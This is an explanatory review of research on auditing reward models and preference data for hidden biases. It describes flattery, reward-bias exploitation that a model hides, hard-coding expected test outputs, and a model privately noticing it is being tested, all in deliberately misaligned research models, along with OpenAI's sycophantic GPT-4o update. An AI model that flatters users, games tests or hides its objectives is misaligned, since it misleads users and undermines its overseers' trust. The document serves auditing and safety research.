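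To test each proposed quality, a language model rewrote answers to have that quality while changing as little else as possible. The quality counted as a bias if it raised the average reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising qualities, then generated and tested variations on them, for a total of 320 candidates per topic.

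One surprising result was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words on questions about politics. The search began when the language model detected a spelling mistake in an answer and proposed typos as a quality. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with typos, but three rounds of variation on that proposal led to triple spaces.

Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, passed all the filters, and 10 of these held up on new prompts. The most worrying grew out of a finding about unsourced quotations, which Wang and colleagues followed up by putting specific false details into answers about made-up events. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time. A gap of 2.52 implies a 93% win rate for the false version under the Bradley–Terry formula.

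Some of the ten biases are debatable. They include suggesting a mental health professional to a user whose belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and adding a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour. Claude disliked these additions and the researchers agreed that they were undesirable, but other people might not. The ten are therefore disagreements between a reward model and Claude that the researchers found convincing, rather than confirmed biases.

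The same study showed that a preference can depend on the topic. Turning an answer into a list hardly changed the reward on varied prompts (+0.02) but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. WIMHF would make this difference harder to see.

Wang and colleagues also tried SAEs. They looked for undesirable features that raised the reward and found the results "not as fruitful", although they still consider the approach viable. They give no numbers, so it is unclear how much effort they put in. After trying both methods, they continued with the one that needed no SAE, and that choice carries some weight because they had no method to defend at the outset.

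Later work suggests that such searches can work with few examples. *RewardExplainer*, released in September 2026, generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by a Mistral reward model. After testing the explanations on edited answers and merging similar ones, the researchers were left with six suspected biases, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these biases improved their results on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy. Needless elaboration was already a well-known bias, so not all six were new.

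Other methods search for individual failures. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for answers that it misjudges. Wang and colleagues point out that such examples do not easily translate into a description of a general bias. Targeted tests can also still uncover less familiar biases. Fein and colleagues looked for and found two, one towards the styles of particular language models and the other towards answers in a certain position.

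### A model with a known secret

Nobody knows every bias in real data, so it is impossible to tell how many a method missed. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a language model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training.

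Three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model. Access clearly helped, but the successful teams could combine several tools, so their success does not show how much the SAE contributed. The SAE's own training data also included the documents about the biases, an advantage that an outside auditor would rarely have.

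Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Two prompting methods that had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the new one. A public SAE that had been trained on neither the new model nor its training documents did better. Among the 20 features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the researchers found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias. It responded to needless decimal places, population figures in brackets and advice to vote, and to the training documents that described these habits.

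The researchers already knew what the model was hiding when they found this feature. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor might have learned little from its usual description. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run the test with uninformed teams and are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

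A larger test was less favourable to SAEs. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or giving way to users who are wrong. An AI agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version with each of 13 sets of tools.

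With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little with any type of training. They helped most clearly on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where they raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15 in 16.

The agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence from the SAE. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have used the same evidence better.

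The AuditBench models were language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the results do not carry over directly to reward models or preference data. WIMHF can also test its features against thousands of votes, while the AuditBench agent received features from only 50 general prompts.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing the methods would require running them on the same data. The GPT-J audit, WIMHF, and Wang and colleagues' search each examined different material, so their findings may differ because of the material rather than the methods. ICAI and WIMHF did share datasets, but nobody knew which biases those datasets contained.

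The methods being compared would also need similar amounts of computation and people's time. WIMHF uses 48,000 language-model judgments to describe one dataset's features. Wang and colleagues' search tested up to 6,400 candidates across 20 topics, trying each candidate on many rewritten answers, and the cost of the judge limited the work to one family of reward models. Zeng and colleagues set a good example by reporting the costs of EvalTree and two alternatives. When each method had to find 20 weaknesses in mathematics, the alternatives cost about 8 and 20 times as much as EvalTree.

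Researchers can test a method against known answers by planting the biases or weaknesses it should find. To test EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues chose a set of weaknesses, generated artificial test results in which a model did worse on the matching questions, and measured how well each of the methods they compared recovered the set. Wang and colleagues planted three biases by adding a bonus to the reward for answers with a certain quality, such as opening with "Sure". The first step of their search often proposed the right quality even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, but it did worse when almost all or almost none of the answers had the quality. They ran only ten trials per setting, so the success rates are rough estimates.

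Planted biases may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary considerably with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural ones. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51% for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest. A comparison of auditing methods should therefore include natural biases too, and the people who check each proposed bias on rewritten answers should not know which method proposed it.

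A researcher could easily plant a bias in preference data to test whether an auditing method finds it. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and in 2,000 of them only one answer ends with a question. The researcher could change labels until the answer with the question wins 1,400 of those pairs. By chance it would win about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 22, so a simple count would confirm the preference once someone suspected it. A method that missed the bias would therefore have failed to identify ending with a question as a quality to check, which is the step SAEs are supposed to make easier.

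## Whether the findings changed how models are trained

The GPT-J audit, WIMHF, SAFER, SARM, SteerRM and BiasReducer all report research experiments, and none reports that a company changed how it trained a released model because of an SAE finding. Separating the studies' own experiments from reuse by other researchers and from documented changes in a developer's production training helps show how far the work has spread.

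Most known changes to training were experiments within the studies themselves. Movva and colleagues flipped 1,000 Arena votes and retrained a small reward model, SAFER dropped suspicious pairs, and Liu and colleagues tuned two small policies.

Examples of reuse are fewer and less clear-cut. SARM borrowed SAFER's contrast formula, but the two teams share members. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adapted the general tool that WIMHF grew out of, so it reused the method but not WIMHF's findings about preference data. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy confirmed a finding of the GPT-J audit when they found a penalty for web addresses in a newer reward model, but their method doesn't need an SAE.

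Smitha Milli, who co-wrote WIMHF with three others, works at Meta, which trains the Llama models. Movva and colleagues have published their code, so any company could run the method on its own data, but their paper does not report that Meta or anyone else has done so. A company could have used SAE features on its preference data without publishing it, or mentioned it deep in a system card or technical report, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that no company has.

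### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI has publicly traced bad behaviour in one of its models to a feedback signal, in an account that does not mention SAEs. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

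The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points lower, so training discourages flattery. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes its total 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher, so training encourages flattery. Neither signal has changed, so an audit of either one would give the same result under both sets of weights.

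Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluation datasets raised no concerns, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured the same kind of approval that the thumbs signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. After the launch, it watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

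Most of the lasting changes OpenAI describes are to its testing. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when the measurements look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine "core training techniques" to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its fuller account, OpenAI does not say whether it removed the thumbs signal, reduced its weight or cleaned the data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

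An SAE audit should reduce that kind of uncertainty. WIMHF would not fit the data directly, because it compares two answers and each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one. The general tool behind it would fit better, since it searches for features of single texts that predict an outcome. It might well have found that agreeing with the user predicts a thumbs-up.

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is better evidence for targeted tests than for automated discovery. OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, but the release process had no test for it. Scoring pairs of flattering and plain answers with the combined reward would have been a more direct check, and it doesn't require an SAE.

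### Google DeepMind's negative results

About a month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had explained why it was giving SAE research lower priority. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task defined without reference to interpretability. The task was detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals).

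Researchers compared SAE features with a linear probe on the model's activations. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe did better on the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. The researchers had expected a handful of SAE features to do better, because such a small classifier has less room to pick up accidental patterns. Classifiers that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

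This result weakens the case for using SAE features to filter safety data. When a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe takes less compute and seems to work better. SAFER did not compare its features with a probe trained to recognise unsafe answers, so its data-cleaning results don't show whether a probe would have done as well or better.

SAEs were more useful for examining the dataset itself. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected such formatting differences before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe as well.

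Of the developers' documents from this period, this one comes closest to an SAE audit of training data, though the dataset was for research and did not concern preferences. The SAE also may not have been necessary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well with simple methods that used no SAE, such as reading the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly.

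In the comments on the DeepMind post, Samuel Marks of Anthropic described a similar lesson from Anthropic's model with a hidden objective. Marks said that searching the model's training data by meaning had been a good alternative to SAEs, so training data was easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and a larger share to correcting a model when no available data isolates the fault.

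Marks's example was a model that might be giving either its own answer or the answer it thinks the user believes. If the user is right, the two answers are the same. Fein and colleagues ran into this difficulty with sycophancy in reward models. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. For sycophancy, creating such data is fairly easy when the questions have known answers, as Fein and colleagues' did, but much harder when nobody knows the right answer.

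*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader change in the team's direction by December 2025, from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Arthur Conmy, a team member, also worked on the search for reward-model biases whose researchers tried SAEs and then set them aside. This overlap is a small but direct sign of how the team's change of view affected work on rewards.

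The negative results matter less for WIMHF than for SAFER or SteerRM, because WIMHF uses an SAE to find patterns in text rather than to explain how a network works. Smith and colleagues consider generating hypotheses about labelled text one of the few promising uses of SAEs, and they still consider SAEs a useful research tool.

### Anthropic and Goodfire look beyond SAEs

Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a project on turn-averaged SAEs, which treat a whole turn of conversation as the unit instead of a single token. That could suit preference data, where a label also covers a whole answer.

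By then Anthropic had a method that could replace SAEs in some audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. Unlike an SAE, this method produces readable text directly, so there are no features to label. The text can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions.

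Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It helped diagnose unwanted behaviour and revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. This documented use of interpretability on a production model examined the finished policy, not the preference data or rewards behind it. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents given the method as a tool did better than agents without it and could succeed without seeing the training data. This would be especially useful to outside auditors, who rarely have that data.

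*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes Anthropic's wider change of direction. The interpretability team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is what SAEs are for. It now favours research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its causes. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

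One stated reason for the change is that Anthropic wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Auditing preference data could help with this because it takes place before training. Monitoring can show that a model has become sycophantic, but it may not show which training signal caused it.

Other researchers now question whether a separate SAE is worth training. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's own neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the early evidence that neurons were hopelessly tangled. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with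 Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model. The same comparison could show what preference training changes in a policy, without the SAE that Ferrao and colleagues used.

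### Obstacles to using the audits

Outside researchers can audit only the preference data that companies release. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and a bias in it may be weak evidence about the data Anthropic uses now. ChatGPT's thumbs data is private. A company could still audit its own private data. WIMHF also ran with an open embedding model, and a developer could use its own language model to describe the features, so the data would never have to leave the company. Secrecy mainly explains why outsiders would not hear about such an audit.

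A more basic obstacle is that human comparisons are only part of what shapes a current model. OpenAI describes reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as well as for whether users like the answers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training models to understand such a specification before other alignment training begins. That step has no votes for WIMHF to explain. WIMHF also leaves out mathematics and coding questions, where developers can often use tests instead of human preferences to reward a model.

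SAEs trained on a reward model's activations cover more of these signals, as long as a learned model produces the score, but they are much larger. WIMHF's SAE has 32 features and 1,536 inputs, which gives it about 98,000 encoder and decoder weights (2 × 32 × 1,536). The SAE for SARM's larger version has about 537 million (2 × 65,536 × 4,096). OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each came with a new reward model, a developer would have to retrain the SAE or at least check that it still fit the new model.

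Fine-tuning an existing SAE may reduce this cost. Smith and colleagues adapted public SAEs to chat data this way, with results about as good as those from SAEs they trained on chat data from scratch. Even WIMHF's small SAEs have a drawback for routine use. Each dataset gets its own features, so a developer can't track a feature by its number from one release to the next. The developer would have to match features by their descriptions, which are often loose, or apply an old SAE to new data and risk missing whatever is new.

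Known biases already have fixes that take less work, such as Shinoda and colleagues' length penalty. For less clearly defined faults, developers can train against a benchmark. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to reduce one kind of failure at a time. It found fixes for all ten kinds it tried without making the models less capable, and no one had to work out which preference pairs had caused the failures.

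Lamparth and colleagues' experiments are a reason to check whether such a fix makes a different fault worse. A benchmark also has to exist before anyone can train against it. An SAE audit is most likely to be worthwhile earlier, when a company is about to add a new source of feedback and does not yet know what that feedback rewards.
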